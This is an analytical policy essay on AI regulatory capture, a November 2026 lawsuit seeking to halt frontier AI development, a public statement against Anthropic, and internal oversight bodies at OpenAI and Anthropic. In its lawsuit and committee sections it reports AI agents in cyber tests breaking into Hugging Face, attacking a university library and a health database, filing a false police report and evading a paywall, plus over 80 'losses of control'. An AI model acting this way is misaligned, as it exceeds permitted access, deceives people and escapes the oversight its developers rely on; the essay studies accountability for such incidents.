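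Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, published in June 2026, looked for capture in news articles. They drew up a list of 27 mechanisms in five categories:

- direct influence on policy, such as lobbying
- conflicting involvement, such as the revolving door
- market influence, such as setting industry standards
- evading the law
- influence on public debate and research

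The researchers applied it to 100 articles. Twenty-five came from a collection they had shared among themselves, and 75 were Reuters articles from three periods between October 2023 and March 2025, around international AI summits and the negotiation of the EU's AI Act. They found 249 instances, and the most common were influence on public debate and evasion of the law. The most common argument against regulation, that it stifles innovation, appeared in 16 of the articles.

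Two researchers coded each article independently. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, some of the same mechanisms for 44 and none of the same for 35. They then resolved each disagreement through discussion. Discussion can correct simple mistakes, but a third person using the same list of mechanisms might still have coded many of the articles differently.

How often lobbying appeared also depended heavily on the choice of articles. It appeared in 40% of the articles from the researchers' own collection and 3% of those from Reuters. Neither figure measures how common lobbying is. Journalists can report an open letter or a lawsuit much more easily than a private meeting, so the articles probably omit the less visible channels that Wei's interviewees worried about.

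Birhane and colleagues also use a much looser definition of capture than Wei's. Their list of what counts includes hyping a technology, complaining about unfair rules and disregarding existing law. But a company that breaks a privacy law has not necessarily gained any control over the regulator, and it may provoke a tougher response. Under Wei's definition, an instance counts only if it led to a policy that harmed the public, and Birhane and colleagues say their study cannot show such effects. Their list is useful for spotting influence that deserves investigation, but their data cannot support their call for policymakers to treat capture as an emergency.

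### Do companies lobby because they know more?

A more innocent explanation for much of this influence is that developers know things legislators need to know. Wei and colleagues accept that this makes some industry involvement inevitable and desirable. Some companies may also want regulation to work, since badly designed rules are bad for business.

Companies that lobby often give policymakers useful information while promoting their own interests. One interviewee recalled that a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials to a congressional hearing, where they mixed helpful information about preventing cybercrime with points that served the company. Similarly, when Anthropic made suggestions on SB 1047, it understood how developers test models but also had an interest in limiting when the state could sue it.

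This explanation best fits private meetings and comments on draft bills. It fits election spending poorly, because an attack ad against Bores did not inform legislators about how AI models behave. It also cannot explain why companies withhold information. If developers mainly wanted officials to be well informed, they would share unfavorable facts as readily as favorable ones, but people in nine of the 17 interviews described something closer to the opposite.

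Legislators could accept developers' knowledge and still protect themselves if they could check it with somebody else. Ayres and Braithwaite gave this role to public-interest groups, but only groups with enough money and expertise to contradict a developer can fill it.

### Who pays the critics

In 2023, industry had hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington, or nearly six for every one who worked for anyone else, according to research that Wei and colleagues cite. The gap between individual groups can be far larger. Leading the Future's campaign against Bores cost more than 300 times what the Midas Project started with, which was $25,000 or less.

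Other critics of AI developers are rich. Politico reported in 2024 that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, had received cryptocurrency worth about $665 million from Vitalik Buterin. Even if the institute could not sell all of it at that price, the gift was several times what Leading the Future says it has raised. Civil society therefore includes a few wealthy organisations and many that can barely afford a lawyer.

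Nobody seems to have counted how many technical specialists work for advocacy groups, but the available evidence suggests that skills are scarcer than money. Birhane and colleagues needed seven experts meeting weekly for 10 months to develop a list of mechanisms and apply it to 100 news articles, and that work did not require access to a model. University researchers could supply more technical help, but they often depend on companies for funding or for the computing power to study large models. One of Wei's interviewees recalled asking a circle of researchers at an AI ethics conference, all very critical of corporate influence, whether they had ever been affiliated with Google DeepMind, and a large share had.

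Wei and colleagues recommend independent funding for this reason, but relying on foundations also creates dependence. Birhane's laboratory, the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, has five funders in addition to any university support. Two of them, Luminate and the AI Collaborative, belong to the philanthropic group of Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay. This does not show that anyone influenced the research. Still, a group with a few large donors can lose much of its budget if one changes priorities, and its staff know which subjects those donors care about.

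The problem is worse when the donor is an AI developer. One of Wei's interviewees thought that large companies might support rules that matched what they already did, because this would impose costs only on their competitors. Anthropic may sincerely believe in the safeguards that Public First promotes and also gain from them in this way. Opponents can cite that possible gain to dismiss Public First's arguments, including the good ones. The group could respond by campaigning for a rule that Anthropic opposed, at the risk of losing its best-known supporter.

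## The November 2026 lawsuit and statement against AI developers

On 12 November 2026, nine days after the midterm elections, four non-profits bypassed legislators and asked a San Francisco court to stop five AI developers from building or releasing more advanced models. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm had co-sponsored SB 1047, published a statement against Anthropic, which was about to go public.

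### What the groups want a judge to forbid

Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Irreplaceable Education Fund sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division, the successor to xAI. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the groups want a judge to stop these companies from developing or deploying new models. *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes the target as "more capable" systems, so existing chatbots could presumably stay on sale. It adds that the groups want to stop AI systems from conducting or directing research into such systems on their own.

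The groups are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that they consider unlawful:

- recursive self-improvement, meaning that AI systems do the work of building better AI systems
- developing AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
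- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

No California statute expressly bans self-improving or superhuman AI, but the Unfair Competition Law lets plaintiffs sue over violations of other laws, and the groups argue that the developers are creating a public nuisance. California's attorney general also argued public nuisance when he sued OpenAI four days later.

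Some of their evidence comes from recent incidents. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) starts with the Hugging Face breach and then cites news reports of others. According to these reports, OpenAI's agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and got into an Australian government health database. Anthropic's models reportedly sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and got around a paywall to reach vote counts from the state of Georgia.

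Much of the rest comes from the companies' own leaders. In 2015 Sam Altman said that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world". Dario Amodei has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at about 25%. The groups also quote Elon Musk on "civilization destruction" and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity".

Some of these statements are stronger evidence than others. Altman made his in the year OpenAI was founded, so it was about AI in general, not any product. Amodei's figure is a personal estimate. The most useful quotation is probably from the papers Anthropic filed with the US securities regulator two days before the lawsuit, in which it warned that an AI catastrophe could be too large for the whole insurance industry to underwrite. Anthropic was describing its own business, and investors could sue if the description was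 misleading. But companies list almost every risk they can think of in such filings, partly to avoid lawsuits, so a court may not treat the warning as an admission that a catastrophe is likely.

Using warnings in this way could also leave outsiders worse informed. If frank statements about danger help people sue, lawyers will advise executives to make fewer of them.

Meta declined to comment on the lawsuit and the other companies did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to its report in Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Bot Mutiny had found no ruling and no response from any defendant as of 13 November. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, so the first real arguments may not come until mid-December or later.

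### Why a judge is unlikely to stop development

The groups must first show standing, a personal stake that entitles them to sue. Under the Unfair Competition Law, private plaintiffs must have lost money or property because of the conduct they challenge, and a group that fears a future catastrophe has not yet lost anything from it. A defence brief from an earlier case, reprinted in HackerNoon's *The OpenAI Case*, cites a California Supreme Court decision that calls the law's standing test "substantially narrower" than the federal one.

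Swenson reports that the four groups say they had to divert resources from planned work to deal with the threats from AI, which may be enough to give them standing to sue. In 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from the California Medical Association, which had sued the insurer Aetna. The court required the spending to serve the association's existing mission and to be separate from the costs of the lawsuit. Public Citizen and the others will therefore have to show what they spent and why the developers' conduct made it necessary. The task is easier for public officials such as the Florida Attorney General, who sued OpenAI in June under the state's consumer protection law and does not have to show that his own office lost money.

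The groups must also connect each developer to a harm. The four other incidents at the start of their complaint all involved OpenAI or Anthropic, and Meta has reported a similar one, but Google and SpaceX can object that the groups have not linked them to any harm. The incidents, such as the hacking of a library, also did very little damage compared with the human extinction that the groups want to prevent. To connect the two, a judge would have to accept a prediction about models that nobody has built yet.

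The remedy may be the biggest obstacle. "More capable" has no agreed measure, so a judge would have to choose one and then supervise research at five companies. California courts can decline to hear unfair competition cases that would require them to set complex economic policy. The developers can also point to SB 53, in which legislators chose to make them publish safety frameworks and let them continue development. The groups could reply that SB 53 does not permit anyone's models to hack a library, but this supports an order against hacking much better than an order against development.

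Other plaintiffs have asked for less. In September, Florida asked the judge in its case to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. That request was still pending when the non-profits sued. Eight states that sued OpenAI in October want to bar it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they share human values. In Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, a plaintiff in Hawaii describes asking for a pause that would end once OpenAI adopted safety measures that the company had called for, including its old commitment to devote 20% of its resources to safety research. Judges would probably find such orders easier to justify, because the company could resume work by meeting the conditions.

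After Florida's request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until it had more safeguards. It is unclear how much Florida contributed to this decision, because OpenAI had been pausing some work since the Hugging Face breach.

Four of the developers have also been sued for the opposite reason. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* (2026) describes a case accusing them of breaking competition law by agreeing to slow down. A court order would avoid this problem, because the companies would be obeying a judge rather than making a deal with each other. It would also bind all five at once, so none would fall behind the others. Some of their chief executives have publicly supported slowing development, and they might dislike such an order less than their lawyers will claim. However, the order would not bind their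 Chinese competitors.

### What discovery could reveal

Even if the groups lose, they could learn a lot through discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side can demand the other's documents, written answers and testimony under oath. In the earlier cases, only regulators could demand internal records from a developer, and California says OpenAI handed over little. Discovery is one of the few ways a private group can investigate hidden action, such as OpenAI staff's decision to let a test continue after an alert in June.

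A lawsuit that authors filed against Anthropic in 2024 for training its models on their books shows how this can work. According to Lieff Cabraser's *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025), the public first learned from the lawsuit that Anthropic had taken books from pirate websites. Lieff Cabraser represented the authors and has an interest in praising the result, but the piracy did affect the outcome. In June 2025 the judge ruled that training a model on books was fair use, but he let the authors continue with their claim about the pirated copies. Anthropic then agreed to pay about $3,000 for each book.

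Justia's docket for *Bartz et al v. Anthropic PBC* shows that in October 2024 the judge gave both sides until 29 August 2025, about a year after the plaintiffs sued, to finish gathering facts. On a similar schedule, the non-profits would finish gathering facts in late 2027, when today's models would be long out of date. Evidence about how managers respond to warnings would stay useful for longer than evidence about any particular model.

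The non-profits may get no documents. The developers will almost certainly ask the judge to dismiss the case, and they can ask to postpone discovery until the judge rules. Even if the case survives, a judge can let the groups' lawyers read sensitive documents while forbidding them to publish any. The public would then see only what came out in open court, and the case could settle before trial, as the authors' case did.

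Discovery also exposes the plaintiffs to demands for information. OpenAI subpoenaed the Midas Project in its dispute with Musk, even though the Midas Project was not a party. The four non-profits are parties, and their claim that they diverted resources makes their budgets and plans relevant. The developers may also ask who funds the non-profits and which insiders they have talked to.

### The statement against Anthropic

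*The MisAnthropic Statement* acknowledges that Anthropic's rivals are also racing to build superintelligence. It singles out Anthropic because the company presents itself as the safety-minded one and uses that reputation to attract investors and staff. It argues that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first".

*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) sets out three further charges by the Center for AI Safety. The Center says Anthropic pitches self-improving AI to investors as one of its main advantages. It also says the company weakened its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in February by dropping its commitments to pause even if competitors did not, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

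The charge about pausing is the easiest to check, because anyone can compare the policy's old and new versions. Anthropic's lobbying record is more mixed, since it helped narrow SB 1047 but later endorsed SB 53. None of the three charges compares Anthropic with OpenAI or Google, so someone could accept them all and still think Anthropic is more careful than its competitors.

Anthropic's usual defence, which predates the statement by years, is that powerful AI is coming anyway and that it is better to have safety-focused companies among the leaders. If that is right, a company that paused alone would only hand the lead to a less careful one. But any developer that considers itself more responsible than its rivals can use this argument to justify going faster.

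More than 1,000 people had signed the statement by 24 November, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*). They include the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and three mathematicians who have won the Fields Medal. These names attract attention, but a mathematician has no special knowledge of how Anthropic makes decisions. Geoffrey Irving's signature is more informative because he was chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests Anthropic's models.

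Some signatories have interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, whose business depends on openly shared models. Lupia and McCubbins advised overseers to look for this kind of motive, though it does not make the signatories wrong.

The coalition is also unusually broad. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Both can object to what the statement calls Anthropic's "self-serving regulation", though Elmore wants much stricter rules and Verdon wants fewer. The signatories urge people to reject Anthropic's "reckless attempt to amass power", but their differences kept them from making a specific demand that the company could meet or refuse.

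Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both supported SB 1047, are not among the roughly 90 people named on the statement's website. Their absence is weak evidence that safety researchers disagree, because someone who shares the concern might still prefer not to single out one company, particularly if a worse one could benefit.

### Why the share price cannot settle it

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. The company raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the largest IPO ever. *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (Combs, 2026) includes a photograph of protest messages in front of Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters.

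| Date in 2026 | Approximate share price |
| --- | --- |
| Offer | $83 |
| 19 November, close | $97 |
| Within a week | Below $83 |
| 4 December | $120 |

The Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reports the first-day rise of 17%. Terrats (2026), in Fortune's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?*, reports the fall. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) reports that the shares were about 45% above the offer price on 4 December.

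Anthropic found buyers despite the statement, but it is impossible to tell from these prices whether the statement had any effect. Economists usually measure the effect of news by comparing a share's price before and after it, allowing for movements in the wider market, but Anthropic's shares had no market price before the statement. A 1% loss, worth about $15 billion, would be undetectable among swings of this size.

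The price might also have risen because investors believed the statement. An investor who hears that Anthropic is racing to be first to build self-improving AI may decide to buy. Shareholders can lose no more than they invested, so even if investors were perfectly informed, the price would not reflect most of the harm that a catastrophe did to everyone else.

Changes in how Anthropic and the people around it act would be better evidence. A restored commitment to pause would be the most convincing, especially if the company cited its critics. Large investors might ask about the February change at shareholder meetings, although ordinary shareholders have less influence than usual because a separate trust helps choose Anthropic's board. Employees might resign and cite the statement's reasons, or recruits might turn down offers. Researchers would need to compare departures with the usual rate,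 since newly rich employees often leave after a company goes public. Two and a half weeks is too short to expect much of this.

The flotation may help outsiders more than the statement did. A listed company must regularly publish its accounts and main risks, and investors can sue if it misleads them. The non-profits quoted Anthropic's warning about uninsurable harm only two days after the company filed it.

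### What each campaign cost

| | Lawsuit | Statement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main cost | Lawyers' time, possibly for years | Staff time to recruit signatories and run a website |
| Risk to organisers | Developers can demand their records | Damaged relations with Anthropic and its staff |
| What it can compel before a ruling | Documents and testimony, if the judge allows discovery | Nothing |
| What it can compel if it succeeds | Compliance with a court order | Nothing |

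Neither campaign seems to have published its budget. The statement must have cost far less than the lawsuit, and signing it took about a minute. Some people backed both campaigns. The statement's signers include Phil Aroneanu, who runs Irreplaceable, and Sarah Gardner, a former head of Heat Initiative.

The lawsuit needs specialists, and its lawyers come from at least three organisations. They include Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey. NJBIZ's *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms* describes the law firm he started in early 2026 as "mission-driven", but it is unclear what, if anything, the four groups are paying it. California lets judges order a losing defendant to pay the legal fees of plaintiffs who have enforced an important public right, which partly solves Olson's free-rider problem. But the lawyers recover those fees only if the case succeeds,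 so the groups or their lawyers would probably have to pay for a lawsuit that revealed important facts but changed nothing else.

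## Ethics boards and trusts inside AI companies

Some AI companies have set up oversight bodies, which are boards, trusts or committees meant to judge the company's conduct independently of its management. Such a body could see a problem early enough to stop it, whereas a lawsuit may force a developer to hand over internal records, but usually too late to prevent harm. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose most of the company's directors.

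### The argument for an inside judge

The argument for these bodies has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Outsiders cannot see enough of what happens inside an AI developer.
2. Watchdog groups cannot afford to look.
3. Regulators depend on the developer for their facts.
4. Therefore, someone who has inside access and is independent of management must judge the developer's conduct.

Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* made an early version of this argument, applied to biased algorithms. Legislators were reluctant to act and companies knew far more than the public, so Katyal looked for accountability within private industry, through codes of conduct, impact statements and whistleblower protection. Katyal wrote before SB 53 and the EU's AI Act existed, and did not oppose regulation.

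Outsiders can check some of what AI companies do, but not all of it. AI Forensics could count Grok's images without xAI's help, and residents could judge a data centre from their own bills. But nobody outside OpenAI could have known that its staff saw an alert on 27 June and let a test continue. The first premise therefore supports an inside judge for testing, security and release decisions, but not for conduct that outsiders can already check.

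The claim that watchdogs lack money is weaker. The Midas Project started with less than $25,000, but the Future of Life Institute received a gift worth hundreds of millions. More money would not have got the Midas Project a copy of OpenAI's internal Safeguards Report. If lack of money were the main problem, it would be simpler to pay watchdogs, as Canada's energy regulator does.

Regulators depend on companies for information. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, spent about a year and a half investigating OpenAI's plan to restructure. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the agreement that followed, states that he was "expressly and solely relying upon" what OpenAI had told him. This dependence results partly from weak legal powers. The European Commission can now test models itself, and will depend on developers less if it does.

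Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would not follow, because they show that outsiders lack access but not that people with access will stay independent. A board member who relies on management for documents and staff has a reason to be tactful, as does a British evaluator who needs a developer's permission to test its next model. Government inspectors or outside auditors could also do the job if they had a legal right to see the records.

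If an inside judge publishes nothing, outsiders also learn nothing new and must trust the judge as well as the managers. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined OpenAI's committee in September 2026, wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the rest of the world should judge all AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". This is good advice for judging the committee too. The argument reasonably supports adding an inside judge to outside oversight, but it only weakly supports relying on that judge alone.

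### Designing a board that can do something

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) divides the task into five questions: what the board's responsibilities are, what its legal structure is, who sits on it, how it makes decisions and whether they are binding, and what resources it has.

"How to Design an AI Ethics Board" suggests six responsibilities for such a board: advising the company's directors, overseeing releases, helping to assess risks, reviewing how the company manages risk, interpreting its ethical principles, and hearing from whistleblowers. The paper describes the decision to release a model as one of the most important points at which to intervene. How much a board can do at that point depends on its expertise, its resources and whether the company must obey it.

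Hearing from whistleblowers may be the most underrated of the six. Schuett and colleagues imagine an engineer who finds a severe flaw and a research lead who threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. The engineer could take sensitive information to an ethics board without leaking it, because the board is part of the company or has a contract with it. SB 53's whistleblower protection might also cover safety staff who reported to such a board.

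A badly designed board can make things worse, because other teams may check less carefully if they expect the board to catch mistakes. This is dangerous if the board has time only for a quick look. Part-time members may lack the time or specialised knowledge to review a company's risk management properly. Some boards have nonetheless mattered. Schuett and colleagues report that DeepMind's internal review committee played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein shapes.

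### Google's council and Axon's board

In 2019, Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council to advise it on the ethics of AI. Many employees objected to one of the members Google had chosen, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Google closed the council a week after announcing it, as Schuett and colleagues recount. The closure shows how easily a company can abolish a body that has no legal standing. But we can't learn much from it about whether outside advisers give good advice, because the council had no time to judge anything Google did.

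Axon, which makes Tasers and body cameras for the police, had had an ethics board for three years when it announced plans in June 2022 to develop Taser-equipped drones for use in schools. It had not consulted the board first. Nine of the 11 members resigned, which effectively ended the board. Later that year Axon set up a new council, which gives feedback on a limited number of products.

Axon also put the drone project on hold that June, though the public outcry over the announcement might have been enough without the board. The members could not block the plan, but they could resign, and the resignation of nearly a whole ethics board is a warning that journalists and customers can easily understand. Each member can resign only once, however, and afterwards the company has fewer critics inside.

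### How OpenAI's committee got legal backing

OpenAI began as a non-profit and later ran its business through a company the non-profit controlled. In December 2024 it proposed to turn the business into a public benefit corporation, a company that can legally pursue a public mission as well as profit. The corporation would run OpenAI, and the non-profit would spend its money on causes such as health care and education. State attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI needed to satisfy those of California, where it operates, and Delaware, where it is incorporated.

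Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition whose organisers include former OpenAI staff and lawyers from Encode and another advocacy group, urged both attorneys general to block the restructuring. Other groups also petitioned California. In early May 2025, OpenAI revised its plan so that the non-profit would keep control. Later that month, OpenAI (2025) told Bonta that many of one petition's legal arguments "collapse under a fair account of the facts" and that some were already before a court in Elon Musk's lawsuit.

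In September 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware warned OpenAI's board about safety after the deaths of several young people who had used its chatbot. They said that the company's charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely and that they would enforce this requirement (MLex, *OpenAI warned over safety by California, Delaware AGs*, 2025). In October, they conditionally allowed OpenAI's revised recapitalization plan to proceed. California signed an agreement with the company, and Delaware issued a Statement of No Objection (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025).

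The two states' conditions are largely the same. California's version includes these terms:

- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the non-profit, and a contract gives it "an effective approval right" over the corporation's actions on safety and security.
- It can demand safeguards or halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- On safety and security, the corporation's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.
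- The committee's chair may not sit on the corporation's board but can attend all its meetings, and receives whatever the directors receive about safety.
- The corporation must give the non-profit the staff and other resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. If they disagree, the non-profit's board decides.

It is hard to say how much of this the coalition achieved. Bonta's investigation began before the coalition's campaign, and the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) credits the concessions to his office's negotiations. Musk's lawsuit and the deaths also put pressure on OpenAI. But the original plan gave the non-profit no explicit role in safety, as Not For Private Gain noted in November 2025, and the final plan gave the non-profit's committee a veto. The campaigners spent months telling two attorneys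 general that they had grounds to object, which probably made such a large change easier to demand.

The coalition did not get what it had asked for, and it still calls the restructuring a major loss for the public. In September 2026 it also published a review of whether OpenAI was keeping each of its promises. Neither state seems to have done this publicly.

### The tests that resumed on 7 July

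The committee's hardest case so far was OpenAI's decision to keep running the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach. According to Not For Private Gain, staff linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June but advised that stopping them "was not required". On 4 July the agents in the tests crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and within days the agents had broken into Hugging Face.

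The committee's authority covers safety practices in developing models as well as in releasing them, so it could presumably have stopped these tests. The public does not know whether anyone told the committee about them. It may have lacked the information it needed to act, or it may have known about the tests and shown poor judgement in letting them continue. The contract may also define "safety and security" too narrowly to cover internal tests, but outsiders cannot check this because OpenAI has not published the contract.

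OpenAI said afterwards that the committee would oversee the company's investigation of the incident. By early September, Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the committee, had not commented publicly on the recent incidents, according to a TechCrunch report relayed in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026).

The committee's record on releases looks better. In October 2025 Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the non-profit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Some evidence emerged in May 2026, when Kolter testified in the trial of Musk's lawsuit that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, that it had delayed others by asking for more information, and that nobody had pushed back. Kolter has an interest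 in showing that the committee works, but was speaking under oath. The reasons for these delays are not public, and neither are the dates, so the delays may have come before the agreement.

In September OpenAI scrapped the release of a new version of Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*). The committee has the final say on releases, but it is unclear whether the committee or management made this decision.

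The committee may also be short of staff. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the non-profit employs anyone to help them oversee the business. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the corporation is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the non-profit a "grantmaking organization". If he sees the non-profit that way, the committee may not be making full use of its right to staff at no charge.

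Most of the non-profit's directors are also poorly placed to act independently of the corporation. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the agreement, notes that nine of the 11 also sit on the corporation's board. The two who do not, Kolter and Christiano, both serve on the committee. OpenAI appointed Christiano about six weeks before its deadline for adding a second director who was not on the corporation's board.

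Since joining, Christiano has said of AI companies' work on algorithms, "I think they should stop that right now" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). So a member can criticise the industry harshly in public, but there is no sign that members may tell the public what the committee decided about a particular OpenAI model.

### Anthropic's trust after the flotation

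Anthropic's trust has no known right to approve models, but it elects four of the company's seven directors and can remove them. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the company's seven founders together hold a special share with 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters. They can use it to elect the other three directors. The people who bought shares in November therefore have very little say.

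The trustees appear to come from outside the company: Neil Shah, a global health expert who chairs the trust; Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve; Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. A fifth seat was vacant in October. Trustees choose their own successors, so Anthropic's managers cannot simply replace a trustee they disagree with.

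The trust does not fully control the seat that gives it a majority on Anthropic's board. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, describes a new check on the trust's power over that seat. One of the trust's four directors is "designated", and without that director the trust and the founders would have three each. If the trust nominates someone for the designated seat, or removes its occupant without alleging misconduct, a committee of Anthropic's board can refuse and put the decision to a vote of employees. Employees who own shares may vote with the share price in mind.

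The trust had also left one of its four board seats empty in October. The board then had the trust's three directors and three others, and under the rules before the flotation, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke any tie, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). While this lasted, a trust designed to check management had in effect left him the casting vote.

Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its unilateral commitments to pause, which November's public statement criticised, was an obvious test for the trust. The company's chief scientist said such commitments no longer made sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*.

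There seems to be no public record of what the trustees thought of the change. They may have agreed with it, since a pause by one company might only help less careful rivals. They may instead have objected in private and lost, or decided not to fight because removing directors is a clumsy way to reverse a single policy. The trust's agreement is not public and the trust does not have to file reports, so outsiders cannot tell whether the trustees carefully approved the change or paid it little attention. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, calls the trust opaque. It also says the trust can stop company decisions, which would make the trustees' silence in February harder to interpret.

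Going public could make it harder for Anthropic to put safety ahead of profit. According to the Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026), the company will probably spend its first years on the stock market asking investors for patience as it burns billions of dollars. Those investors cannot outvote the founders, and Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation protects directors from lawsuits if they prioritize safety over profit. But investors can still sell their shares, and a falling share price would affect everyone at Anthropic who owns stock.

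### The four bodies compared

| | Google's council | Axon's board | OpenAI's committee | Anthropic's trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who appoints members | Google | Presumably Axon | The non-profit's board | The existing trustees |
| Who pays | Presumably Google | Presumably Axon | The corporation must provide reasonable resources | Unclear |
| Access to information | Never tested | Not consulted about the drones | The chair can attend the corporation's board meetings and receives the directors' safety information | Unclear |
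| Power to block | None, as an advisory body | Could not block the drones | Can halt a release | Indirect, through the directors it elects |
| Right to publish | Unclear | Unclear, but members resigned publicly | None known | None known, and no duty to report |

OpenAI's committee has the strongest formal powers, while Anthropic's trustees have the most control over their own membership. None of the four bodies has a clear right to publish its findings. This is a serious gap because, without that right, an oversight body can do little to reduce the information asymmetry that was supposed to justify creating it.

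### Ethics washing

The main objection to these bodies is that a company can ignore or abolish them, and can meanwhile use them to persuade politicians that new laws are unnecessary. Axon ignored its board, and Google abolished its council. Schuett and colleagues use "ethics washing" to describe ethical principles that serve mainly as public relations, and critics apply the term to ethics boards as well.

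OpenAI's history suggests that a board can fail even when it has real authority. In *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, Harrison Dupré (2026) reports testimony from Mira Murati, the company's former chief technology officer, that Sam Altman once told her its lawyers had cleared a model to skip an internal safety board. Murati said this was untrue. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, but he was back within days after a staff revolt.

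It is harder to show that oversight bodies ward off regulation. The best evidence is the California agreement, in which Bonta agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring on terms that included maintaining the committee and its powers. But California still sued the company a year later, and the state passed SB 53 even though such bodies existed. Politicians may have regulated less because of these bodies, but nobody can observe what laws they would have passed without them.

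### How much does legal backing help?

Defenders of oversight bodies can reply that the problem is weak legal foundations, not the bodies themselves. Google's council lasted only as long as Google wanted it, while OpenAI's committee is backed by a contract with the corporation and an agreement with the state.

This backing makes the committee harder to abolish. OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general can end only if both sides consent in writing, and a San Francisco court would settle any dispute. However, the agreement seems to let OpenAI change the committee's authority as long as it notifies the attorney general in advance. He could argue in court that a change broke the agreement's other terms, but he has no explicit veto.

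The backing also makes the committee harder to ignore. If OpenAI released a model that the committee had rejected, it would break the contract and the agreement, and Bonta could sue. But he would first have to find out, and the agreement does not require OpenAI to send him the committee's decisions. It does give his office meetings with the corporation's senior staff every quarter and with some of the non-profit's directors twice a year. He can also hire experts at the non-profit's expense, but only to review a few major changes, such as a sale of the corporation, not to check whether the committee is doing its job.

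The Hugging Face breach showed that Attorney General Bonta still depended on OpenAI for information a year after the agreement. Despite the regular meetings, his office had to subpoena the company, and still complained that it received too little. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI admitted more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27 of them.

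His lawsuit relies on other laws, so it may not test the agreement. But one of the two defendants is the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit whose committee was supposed to prevent unsafe conduct. California is treating the overseer as partly responsible for what it failed to stop. That may encourage the committee to intervene earlier next time, but it also gives its members a legal reason to say as little as possible about what they knew.

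Only the attorney general can easily enforce the agreement, because its terms apply only to that office and OpenAI. Not For Private Gain can publish a list of possible violations, but that gives it no right to sue over them. If a future attorney general loses interest, the committee's legal backing will be much weaker.

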